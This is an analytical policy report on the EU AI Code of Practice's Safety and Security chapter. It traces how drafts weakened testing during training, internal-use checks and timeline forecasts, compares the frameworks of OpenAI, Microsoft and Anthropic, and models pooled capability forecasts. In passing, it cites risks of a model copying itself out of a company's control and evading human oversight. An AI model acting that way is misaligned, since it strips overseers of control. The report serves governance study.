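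| During training | 11.2: collect evidence at "regular milestones" | 6.2: assess risks at "pre-defined milestones" | II.2.2: assess risks at milestones set before training starts | 1.2: run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points |
| Example of a compute step | Every four-fold increase | Every two- to four-fold increase | Every two- to four-fold increase | Training compute is one of six kinds of example |
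| When a higher tier is near | No separate rule | 6.2: collect more evidence before the next milestone | II.2.2: have safeguards in place before the model reaches the tier | 1.2: assess more broadly or deeply; 4.2: act if the risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable |
| Before staff use the model | No separate rule | 6.3: assess before deploying "internally or externally" | Wider access is an example of a milestone | Wider access is an example of a trigger point |
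| After release | 11.3: repeat evaluations at least every six months | 6.4: reassess at least every six months | II.8.7: update the Model Report after material changes | 7.6: update after material changes, and in most cases every six months for the most capable models |

Each draft gave the compute steps only as an example, so they were never binding. The drafters did not explain where the four-fold figure in the first draft came from, but they may have taken it from Anthropic's policy at the time, which used the same interval.

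The example range in the second draft left companies a lot of room. In the calendar example, the training run used 4×10^26 operations and took 80 days. Assuming that training methods stayed the same, a company that tested at every doubling from the legal threshold of 10^25 operations would run five checks, on days 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If it tested at every four-fold increase, it would run only two, on days 8 and 32, and then use the last 60% of the run's computing power without another check. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the second draft suggested that milestones could be further apart early in training and closer together later.

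The fixed set of assessment stages became optional. Commitment 6 of the second draft required companies to go through a risk management process before training, during training, before deployment and during deployment. The process was much like the full assessment in the final text, although the methods could differ from stage to stage. Commitment II.2 of the third draft required companies to assess risks "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle", starting during development, but still had separate measures for planning and for development. In the final text, companies run quick tests at points they choose, and the complete process is compulsory only before release.

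The recitals of the final chapter keep the idea behind the stages. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that model evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle". This wording helps the AI Office argue that a company should test more often, but it is weaker than a list of compulsory stages.

#### Preparing for the run

The second draft required a company to have its Framework ready before it started the final training run. The third draft moved the deadline to four weeks after notification, which the drafters described as a clarification to take account of the notification rules. This change could make the deadline earlier or later, depending on when a company notified. In the calendar example, the company notified on 25 January and started training on 1 February, so its deadline moved from 1 February to 22 February. If it had notified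 on 1 November, the Framework would have been due on 29 November, two months before training.

The third draft guarded against the later deadline by requiring companies to define and document their milestones "before training starts". The company in the example would have had to choose its checks by 1 February, three weeks before its Framework was due. The final text has no such rule, so the company could pass its first two trigger points before its Framework was due. This weakened the duty for companies that notify shortly before training.

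The second draft also required evaluators to be ready before the training run, with tests that the company had already designed and tried out. The drafters removed this from the lifecycle measures in the third draft, saying they wanted to avoid overlap, and referred readers to Measure II.4.11. But that measure covers the evaluators' qualifications, time, computing power and access to the model, not whether they are ready when training starts, so the duty to prepare early disappeared.

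#### Milestones and warning signs

The third draft added new kinds of milestones, which the drafters said were meant to allow for technical developments and keep the Code "future-proof". Besides compute, a company could use stages of development, such as a round of fine-tuning, or metrics, such as a set evaluation score or level of training loss. Training loss measures how far a model's predictions are from its training data.

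The final text kept compute and development stages as examples of assessment triggers and added time and inference compute. It does not mention metrics, though companies may still use them because the list is open. All six kinds of example in the final text depend on the company's actions or the calendar. A trigger based on metrics would depend on the model itself, so a sudden jump in a continuously measured score would lead to an assessment even if the next scheduled check was a month away. The third draft also had companies set up procedures, such as automated benchmarks that run in real time, to spot changes in risk that "warrant pausing development". Measure 1.2 of the final text has no rule about pausing.

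The third draft was also stricter about when safeguards had to be ready. At each milestone, a company had to assess whether the model could foreseeably reach a tier by the next milestone for which the company lacked adequate safeguards. If so, it had to put those safeguards in place before the model reached the tier. The invented company expected further training to move Model A into Tier 2 after two months, but needed four months to build the safeguards. Under the third draft, it would have had to keep Model A below Tier 2 until they were ready.

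The closest rule in the final text is the part of Measure 4.2 that applies when the risks will foreseeably "soon" stop being acceptable. It is broader because it also applies after release. But "soon" is vaguer than "by the next milestone", and the company can choose among several kinds of measures. The drafters may have preferred one general rule to a separate rule for training, but they did not publish their reasons. On balance, the change weakened the duty during training because the duty is no longer tied to a clearly defined moment.

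In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters (2025) called the second draft a significant improvement but found some of its language ambiguous and its rules on deployment decisions unclear. In the third draft, the drafters merged the commitment on development and deployment decisions with the one on judging whether risks are acceptable, to "streamline the process". They did not mention his paper, so there is no evidence that he influenced the change.

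#### Forecasts for a model in training

The third draft would have given the AI Office a forecast for each new model while the company was still training it. Under Measure II.9.2, a company had to send the Office an "adequacy assessment" within four weeks of notification, unless the model was a modified version of one already assessed as safe. The assessment had to describe the model, the company's plans for managing its risks, and all available forecasts, especially of the capabilities and risk tier the company expected the model to reach.

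The company would have had to update this assessment at its milestones if significant risks had arisen during development, something material had changed, the model was not yet on the market, and the company had not completed an assessment of it in the previous 12 weeks. Examples of significant risks included AI tools that made researchers five times as productive and a model that could copy itself out of the company's control.

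In the calendar example, the AI Office would have received the forecast for the new model by 22 February, three weeks into training. Under the final text, it receives the company's general timeline estimate with the Framework, by 1 March. That estimate need not name a model, so the Office may not learn what the company expected of this one until it receives the Model Report on 15 June at the earliest, when the company has finished training the model and is releasing it.

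Removing the model-specific assessment is probably the most important loss for anyone who wants the forecasts to serve as an early warning. The drafters did not publish their reasons for it. According to the third draft, many respondents, "in particular providers", had complained that the second draft's assessments of companies' Frameworks would create too much paperwork for too little safety benefit. They wanted assessments after material changes rather than at fixed intervals. The drafters had already simplified the process in March and wrote that they expected to streamline it further. Removing the model-specific assessment fits that plan, though other objections may have played a part.

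Not everyone thought the burden was excessive. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had commented on the first draft with the policy researcher Dean Ball in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. In his own *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that big companies could mostly comply even with that draft's most intensive requirements, but added that this "doesn't mean all is well". If he was right, the largest companies could have produced these reports, so the case for cutting them depends on whether they would have been useful.

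#### Use inside the company and repeat assessments

The second draft had a clear rule for models that only a company's own staff use. Measure 6.3 required a company to assess the risks before deploying a model "internally or externally", and to document the evidence fully. In the calendar example, several hundred employees start using the model on 26 April, so the company would have had to finish the assessment by then, seven weeks before the public release on 15 June.

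The third draft made wider access to a model one example of a milestone, and the final text makes it one example of a trigger point. The only reason the drafters gave was a general effort to remove overlap. They may also have doubted whether the AI Act covers models that a company has not released, but the third draft does not give this as a reason. It still required companies to consider internal use when they reviewed their Frameworks. The final text prohibits internal use of a model unless the company has found the risks acceptable, but a company no longer has to complete a documented assessment at that stage, which weakened the duty considerably.

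The first two drafts had companies repeat their assessments after release at least every six months. The drafters dropped the fixed interval in the third draft so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", and required companies to update the Model Report only after a material change. The final text restored the six-month interval, but only for a signatory's most capable models. A company with four models on the market would have had to reassess all four every six months under the second draft, but would now usually have to reassess only its most capable one.

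## What signatories have said and published

The European Commission asked existing developers to sign the Code before 1 August 2025, which gave them about three weeks to read the final text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this date was not a deadline, so developers may still sign at any time.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission names xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under the provisions examined here, xAI has the same duties to forecast and to test during development as OpenAI or Google.

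Many of the 21 signatories probably don't have to write a Framework or give a timeline estimate. Developers that neither build models with systemic risk nor plan to can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the list of signatories does not show which companies have signed it. Fastweb, for example, is an Italian telecoms operator and is unlikely to have a model near the frontier.

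The list is also an imperfect record of who has signed, because the Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be named. An earlier copy had 28 names, including a company called Accexible that is no longer listed, and the Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are missing from the current list, but that alone doesn't prove that they refused to sign.

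Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, which had been published eight days earlier.

### The reasons companies gave

Kaplan said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He also predicted that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (CIO Dive, 2025). He does not name a particular measure in either report. The timeline estimate would fit his objection, because Article 55 requires a company to assess its existing models and does not mention future ones. Meta refused to sign, so it has no duty under the Code to forecast anything.

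xAI announced its decision on 31 July, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its own explanation, quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, began with the statement that it "supports AI safety".

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the current version, which the Board then did. Most of the announcement is about data centres, education projects and start-up funds. On safety, OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing what it already did, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework (the policy it has used since 2023 to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities) and the system cards it publishes with major models. It also wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups.

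Anthropic was the most positive about the Code's contents. It wrote that the Frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", its voluntary policy on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It also argued for flexibility. Anthropic had revised its policy several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards had to stop, and it thought the industry was still working out how to assess the risks in the Code. This is a fair description of the science, but it also supports leaving the details to companies.

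Google signed with reservations. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version had, but that "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets" could still hold back AI in Europe. The worry about approvals is hard to match to the Safety and Security chapter, which doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so any delay would have to come from the company's own assessment. The worry about trade secrets fits the timeline estimates better, since the date a company expects to pass the next risk tier could reveal when it will train its next large model, though Google did not mention these estimates.

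Microsoft followed a day later. Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said the company was signing to build trust in its models and to show its "long-standing compliance with EU law". She added that the Act would benefit from simplification.

The announcements by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't mention timeline estimates or testing models during training, perhaps only because all three companies were writing for politicians and customers. As a result, there is no public record from July 2025 of how these companies understood either duty.

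### What companies may keep private

The AI Office sees each Framework in full, but the public may see nothing. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Framework only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary if each of its models counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

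Samwald and colleagues specified that the published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. They set no such minimum for the summary of a Framework, so a company can omit the timeline estimates from it without clearly breaching the measure.

Whether publishing these forecasts is "necessary" is debatable. If several developers disclosed that they expected to pass their next cyber tier within a year, hospitals and power companies could use the warning to strengthen their systems, which would reduce the risk. But a company that announces it is eight months from a more dangerous model may encourage its competitors to hurry. The company first judges whether publication is necessary, and the AI Office would have to object if it disagreed.

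Therefore, if a company's public document contains no estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether the company left it out of the summary, which Measure 10.2 allows, or never made one, which would breach Measure 1.1(2)(c).

### Published policies before and after the Code

Large developers had been publishing safety policies for some time before the Code was finished. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft, measure by measure, with such documents from more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For most measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies.

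They were looking for precedent and did not judge whether any company complied, which limits what the count can show. A policy that promises to "monitor trends in capabilities" would be relevant to a forecasting measure, but a company could keep that promise for years without writing down a forecast date. A passage in a policy is also weaker evidence than a record of what the company did.

Several companies have since written or revised their documents with the Code in mind.

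OpenAI now has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) announced the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Senate Bill 53 and as the "publicly available summary" of its Framework under the Code, so there should be a longer version that only the AI Office sees. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where it goes further than the law.

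Similarly, Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for Senate Bill 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may differ from what regulators require.

Microsoft has kept to a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's. It is a February 2026 revision of a policy first published a year earlier. In the change log, Microsoft explains that the revision followed the final Code and new laws in California and New York. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the Code's four specified risks, to those Microsoft tracks. This is some of the best available evidence that the Code has changed what a company does, although the American laws may account for part of the change.

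| Document | Connection with the Code | Checks before release | Timeline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Public summary of its Framework | Tests before deployment; assessment during development "may take place", at no stated points | Not published; none in the sections on risk assessment and tiers |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | Change log gives the Code as one reason for the revision | During pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment | Not published; Microsoft does not mention a fuller version |
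| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | Covers "other regulatory requirements" besides Senate Bill 53 | Not mentioned in Anthropic's short description | Not mentioned in Anthropic's short description |

"Not published" describes only the public text, and the AI Office may have an estimate from any of the three companies.

The American laws may help explain the missing dates. California requires large developers to publish a framework, but its law has no counterpart to Measure 1.1(2)(c). A company that writes one public document for both jurisdictions has a legal reason to include its tiers and safeguards, but no clear one to include its forecasts.

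### Checks during development

Microsoft's schedule is much more specific. The company runs what it calls a leading indicator assessment at each of the four moments in the table, and at least every six months for models in scope, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Microsoft says it checks this often so that it can pause, review the model and add safeguards if capabilities have risen significantly.

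Microsoft first assesses a model with benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do on a particular risk, then rate the model low, medium, high or critical. This closely matches the Code's sequence of lighter-touch evaluations followed by broader or deeper assessment.

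However, Microsoft does not specify how many checks to run "during pre-training", so there could be one or ten. In the calendar example, pre-training runs for 80 days, from 1 February to 22 April. A company following Microsoft's schedule could run one check in February and the next on 22 April, when the model was complete. A company testing at each doubling of compute would have run four by then. Microsoft also has no separate trigger for giving more staff access to an unreleased model, though in the example its check at the end of pre-training would come four days before staff get that access.

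General benchmarks can also miss dangerous capabilities. General abilities are easy to measure and tend to rise along with dangerous ones, but a model trained mainly on biology could be unremarkable at mathematics and still know a lot about pathogens. Microsoft acknowledges something similar when it writes that it intends to move towards testing dangerous capabilities directly as evaluations mature.

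Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes cannot separate them. It therefore has to replace its benchmarks as models improve, which also makes forecasting harder because a score of 60% on the 2026 set will not mean the same as 60% on the 2027 set. Microsoft could still measure a trend by running the old and new sets side by side for a while, but its framework does not include this step.

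Microsoft runs the assessment on a model it fine-tunes, whether its own or another company's, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company used, it assumes 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines use the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified model. The fraction is a crude measure of danger because a small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning can add a specific skill.

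OpenAI's public text is vaguer. The company writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, and lists the kinds of evidence it may use. The only fixed point is before deployment, when models are screened with automated tests that have pass marks set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it, so OpenAI follows up high scores with expert testers and more expensive outside evaluations.

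The public summary neither describes nor justifies any trigger points, as a Framework must. The version OpenAI gave the AI Office may do so.

OpenAI's statement of scope has a more important limit. The processes in the document apply to released models. They apply to internally used models only in some cases, and then only to the risk that a model gets around oversight. In the calendar example, several hundred employees use the new model for seven weeks before release. Under OpenAI's wording, the framework might cover the risk that the model evades human control in those weeks, but not the risk that someone in the company uses it to plan an attack. Measure 4.2 covers any use of a model and all its systemic risks. The difference may be smaller in practice because OpenAI has other policies, including the Preparedness Framework.

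### Tiers without dates

A company must define its next risk tier before it can estimate when it will pass that tier, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published tiers for all four specified risks.

| Specified risk | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three tiers | Four levels |
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | Four levels |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, which it calls exploratory except for AI self-improvement | None yet; four levels for the related risk of advanced autonomy |
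| Harmful manipulation | None | None yet |

Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for loss of control and manipulation before release, and what risk to accept. OpenAI thinks that manipulation through influence operations is best handled by monitoring after deployment, because testing a model beforehand shows little about it. This argument has some merit. The effect of a propaganda campaign depends on how many accounts it controls and whom it reaches, and a laboratory test covers neither. But the Code still requires signatories to define a risk tier for manipulation.

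The gap also affects the forecasts, because Measure 1.1(2)(c) applies to each risk for which a signatory has "defined systemic risk tiers". On a literal reading, a company that has not defined them does not have to give an estimate. It would be in breach of Measure 4.1, but the AI Office would have to establish that before it could ask for an estimated date.

Where the companies have tiers, they describe them mostly in words. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young. The Code requires tiers to be "measurable", which matters for forecasting. Microsoft's scale for advanced autonomy is the easiest to put in numbers. At the medium level, a model can do software tasks that take a person a few hours. At the high level, it can do a range of tasks worth "multiple days" of human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks as well as experts.

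Suppose a model can do four-hour tasks and the task length that models can handle doubles every four months. If "multiple days" means two eight-hour working days, models will reach the threshold after two doublings, or 8 months. If it means five, they will need 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. The forecast therefore differs by five months depending on the definition, before the company has considered any uncertainty about progress. If a company has a precise internal definition, it should put that definition in its Framework.

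Describing risk levels in words also makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft each had a model that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. OpenAI would put its model in Tier 2. Its next tier begins when a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Microsoft would rate its model high, one level below critical. A model becomes critical if it gives an expert similar help, or if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. That second condition may well be easier to meet than either of OpenAI's, so Microsoft could correctly forecast an earlier date for reaching its next level than OpenAI, even with the same model and the same expectations of progress.

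The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the forecast depends only on OpenAI's own models. Microsoft takes into account how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including models that anyone can download. As those improve, the same Microsoft model adds less, and the company could conclude that it poses a lower risk than before. To estimate when its models would reach the next risk level, Microsoft would therefore have to forecast its competitors' progress too, and it might push the date back because another company had released a dangerous model.

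OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty further complicates the forecasts. It regards the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible safety margin, but it also determines which tier OpenAI should forecast next. A model placed in Tier 2 as a precaution has, for practical purposes, reached it, so the company should then estimate a date for Tier 3. There is no published tier above Tier 3. Once a model reaches Tier 3 for cyber offence, OpenAI will need to add a fourth tier to meet Measure 4.1 and to have a further tier to forecast.

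Microsoft has published only two remarks about timing. It says it tracks capabilities that it believes "could emerge over the short-to-medium term", and it acknowledges "uncertainty over which capabilities may emerge and when". The Code asks signatories to express this uncertainty as a range or distribution, with reasons. METR's template has blanks for such figures, so a company that wanted to publish its estimates could use that format.

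### Promises to pause

Companies also promise in their published policies to hold back when risks are too high, but these promises differ from Measure 4.2 and from one another.

Microsoft's commitment is the plainest. If it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until safeguards are adequate. Like Measure 4.2, this covers both training and release. But Microsoft's commitment depends on whether it can reduce the risk, while Measure 4.2 depends on whether the risk is acceptable now. In the earlier example, a company needed four months to build safeguards for a model two months from the next tier. Under Microsoft's wording, the company could arguably continue training, since it knows how to solve the problem and only needs time. Under Measure 4.2, it would have to ensure that the risks will remain acceptable before proceeding.

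Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risks are too high is not deployed until further safeguards reduce them, and a model whose risks are acceptable may be approved for continued development and internal use. The framework does not specify what happens to development when the risks are too high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this. A model that reaches its High threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches its Critical threshold during development must have sufficient safeguards at that point, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

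Models between the two thresholds can stay in development without the safeguards that deployment would need. This can be consistent with the Code, because a model that only a few researchers can use may pose an acceptable risk even if the same model would not on the open market. But the company has to determine under Measure 4.2 that the risk is acceptable, and it can't assume this just because the model has not reached the Critical threshold.

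Anthropic has changed its position the most, moving away from the Code. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

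The argument has some force for a company acting alone, because a pause by one developer does not remove the danger if another has a similar model a month later. It is a weaker reason for a promise that depends on the size of the company's lead, because the company judges its own lead and will be under the most commercial pressure to continue when its competitors are close. The argument is also much weaker where competitors are bound by the same rule. Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed up to Measure 4.2, but Meta has not.

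Measure 4.2 still binds Anthropic too, whatever the size of its lead. If Anthropic found that the risks of a model in training were unacceptable and a competitor was a month behind, its voluntary policy would no longer require it to pause, but as a signatory it could not proceed until it had made the risks acceptable. Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy does not change that commitment, because the document that counts under the Code is the Framework Anthropic gives the AI Office, which it keeps separate from that policy.

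Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework could still conflict inside the company. Staff may work mainly from the voluntary policy, which Anthropic describes as reflecting its view of best practice. Anthropic could also try to write the competitive argument into the framework's criteria for accepting a risk. That would be a marginal-risk clause, which the AI Office wants companies to invoke only in exceptional circumstances. Frontier developers usually have a close competitor, so a standing rule that applied whenever one was close would be hard to describe as exceptional.

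## Pooled forecasts and how accurate capability forecasts have been

Measure 1.1(2)(c) allows a company to take into account forecasts made with other developers. On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce discussed producing these forecasts through a survey. Every developer would answer the same questions twice a year, and the organiser would remove the companies' names and combine the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets up panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI*. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predict world events consistently better than others. The institute also works on ways to encourage truthful forecasts about distant events, which is difficult because nobody can check the answers for years.

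Signatories asked how often they would have to answer the survey and how it would affect their compliance. Under the Code, using pooled forecasts is optional and does not replace a company's own estimate, which partly answers the second question.

How often to run the survey depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year, so an annual survey could be badly out of date for much of the year. Twice a year is a reasonable compromise, and answering should take little staff time compared with evaluating a model.

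### What followed the March meeting

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public decision on whether the survey will go ahead. CADE's summary of the Taskforce's next reported meeting, on 17 July, covers monitoring after release, marginal-risk clauses and copyright, but not forecasting. The meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives under the Code, which could have included the survey.

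This silence is only weak evidence that the idea has been dropped. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* reported that the Office publishes only high-level summaries of the Taskforce's meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, so companies could be running a trial without announcing it. The Office must convene the Taskforce at least once a year. The Taskforce can also gather views from outside organisations, so the Forecasting Research Institute could stay involved.

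In October 2026 the European Commission published implementation priorities for Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk inside a company, with a detailed checklist for its main measure. Signatories do not seem to have a comparable guide to forecasting.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office presented a "stocktaking" of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. Such a review could give forecasters a common starting point, but it does not provide dates for future capabilities.

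### Why combining forecasts can help

Combining forecasts works best when several people estimate the same thing and make different mistakes. Suppose four forecasters estimate how many months it will be until some developer has a model that succeeds at 80% of 20-hour hacking tasks. They answer 8, 10, 16 and 18 months, and the first such model arrives after 12. Their individual errors average four months, but the mean of their answers, 13 months, is off by only one because some guessed too early and others too late.

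An identity that holds for any set of forecasts explains the gain:

(error of the mean)² = average squared error − average squared distance from the mean

In the example, this is 1 = 18 − 17. The squared error of the mean is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average squared error, and the difference grows with their disagreement. If all four had answered 16 months, averaging their answers would not have reduced the error.

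Forecasters' probabilities can also be combined in several ways. The median is the middle answer, so one extreme answer barely affects it. The mean gives every answer equal weight. A third method converts each probability into odds, takes their geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability, which gives more influence to answers close to 0% or 100%. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the mean is 25.5% and the odds method gives about 9%. None of these methods is always best, but the choice can matter a great deal when only a few people answer.

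Pooling would help less if each developer forecast its own models, because one company passing a tier is a different event from another company passing it. Averaging these forecasts describes a typical company and does not cancel out errors, while governments and security teams usually need to know when the first company will pass the tier.

### How a median can hide the first company to cross

Five invented companies answer the same two questions about their own models and a common cyber tier:

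| Company | Chance of passing the tier within six months | Central estimate, in months |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4 |
| B | 10% | 20 |
| C | 8% | 24 |
| D | 5% | 26 |
| E | 5% | 30 |
| Median | 8% | 24 |
| Mean | 24% | 21 |

Someone who saw only the median would conclude that the tier was two years away and that little would happen in the next six months. But Company A alone has a 90% chance of passing it in that time, so the chance that at least one company does so cannot be lower than 90%. If the five outcomes are independent, it is:

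1 − (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 93%

The mean is only slightly better at 24%, and the odds method gives 16%. All three methods summarise the group, but the warning comes from a single answer.

The survey could avoid this by publishing the chance that at least one developer will pass the tier, along with the earliest estimate. This would reduce anonymity, because Companies B to E would each know that the early answer was not their own and could probably guess whose it was. In a group this small, the survey cannot publish any figure that shows the danger without also disclosing something about Company A.

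The AI Office would not depend on the pooled figure, because each company's Framework already gives it that company's estimate. The median would mislead people who see nothing else, such as the other companies or a hospital deciding how urgently to improve its security.

### Different tiers and changing questions

The example assumes that all five companies use the same tier, but under the Code each company defines its own. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can do three-hour tasks, and both expect that length to double every four months. If one company's next tier starts at 8 hours and the other's at 20, they will correctly estimate that they will reach those tiers in 5.7 and 10.9 months, respectively. The average, about 8 months, is not a forecast for either tier.

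The problem gets worse once a company passes its tier, because its next estimate is for a higher one. Suppose the survey asked each of the five companies when it would exceed the highest tier it had reached. Company A passes its tier in month 4 as predicted, and at the next survey, in month 6, it estimates that the following tier is 15 months away. The other four companies keep their predicted dates, so the mean date moves from month 21 to month 24. The later mean makes progress appear to have slowed, even though every forecast is still on track and one company now has a more dangerous model.

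Questions that do not depend on companies' tiers would solve this. The survey could ask when each company expects 80% success on 20-hour hacking tasks, with the same tasks and testing rules for every company. Each company would then convert the result into its own tiers. This would be fairly easy for cyber offence, where testers can measure task length. It would be hardest for harmful manipulation, for which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a tier.

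### Few forecasters with similar evidence

The survey would have few participants. The European Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". Meta has refused to sign and DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so the forecast date for "any signatory" to pass a threshold could be later than the date the first developer passes it.

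Adding companies would help less than one might expect, because they rely on much of the same evidence. They read the same research, buy similar chips and hire from one another. If each forecast has a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the mean of n forecasts is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This table shows the result when each company is typically wrong by six months:

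| Number of companies | Typical error if mistakes are independent | Typical error if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 | 2.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 20 | 1.3 months | 4.7 months |

The correlation of 0.6 is illustrative. At that level, increasing the pool from five companies to twenty improves the forecast by less than a week. Adding a few forecasters who do not work for the developers might improve it more than adding another developer, because their errors are more likely to differ from the developers'.

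### A shared stake in the answer

Developers may also share a reason to give late dates. An early estimate can oblige a company to pay for safeguards sooner, and if the whole industry reported early dates, regulators might ask for stricter rules. If the four forecasters in the earlier example each added six months to their honest answers, the mean would rise from 13 months to 19 and its error from one month to seven, because averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares.

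Some companies have the opposite incentive, because claiming that a powerful model is close can impress investors. These biases might partly cancel out, but nobody can rely on that.

Anonymity could make a company more candid, because a pessimistic answer cannot embarrass it, or more careless, because nobody can trace a bad forecast back to it. To discourage carelessness, the survey's operator could keep a confidential record of each company's answers and score them later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, a company that had said 90% would score 0.01 and one that had said 8% would score 0.85. Companies get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, but this only encourages honest forecasts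 if they care about the score, for example because the AI Office gives less weight to estimates from companies with poor records.

It also matters who in the company answers. Under Measure 8.1, companies separate ownership of a risk from risk assurance, the independent checking of how it is managed. The team planning the next model knows most about training plans, so a company could have that team draft the answers and the assurance staff review them. Measure 8.2 supports this arrangement by requiring that people with these responsibilities have access to the information they need.

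The AI Office would still depend on companies to report their starting scores and computing plans honestly. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations criticise the reliance on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. This would also let the EU check two of the main inputs to a forecast.

### Confidentiality and competition law

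The date a company expects to reach a new capability reveals a good deal about its product plans. EU competition law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which can include exchanges of sensitive information. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, combined data raises less concern if any one company's figures are hard to identify.

With few participants, it may not be hard to work out a company's answer from the average. If only two companies take part, each can calculate the other's answer. Changes in membership can also reveal answers. Suppose the average date for four companies is month 24 of a fixed calendar, and a fifth company joins the next survey. If the average falls to month 22 and the other four have not changed their answers, the newcomer must have said month 14, because 5 × 22 − 4 × 24 = 14. The operator could reduce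 this risk by rounding results, publishing them only above a minimum number of participants, or delaying them, though a delay would make the forecast less useful as a warning.

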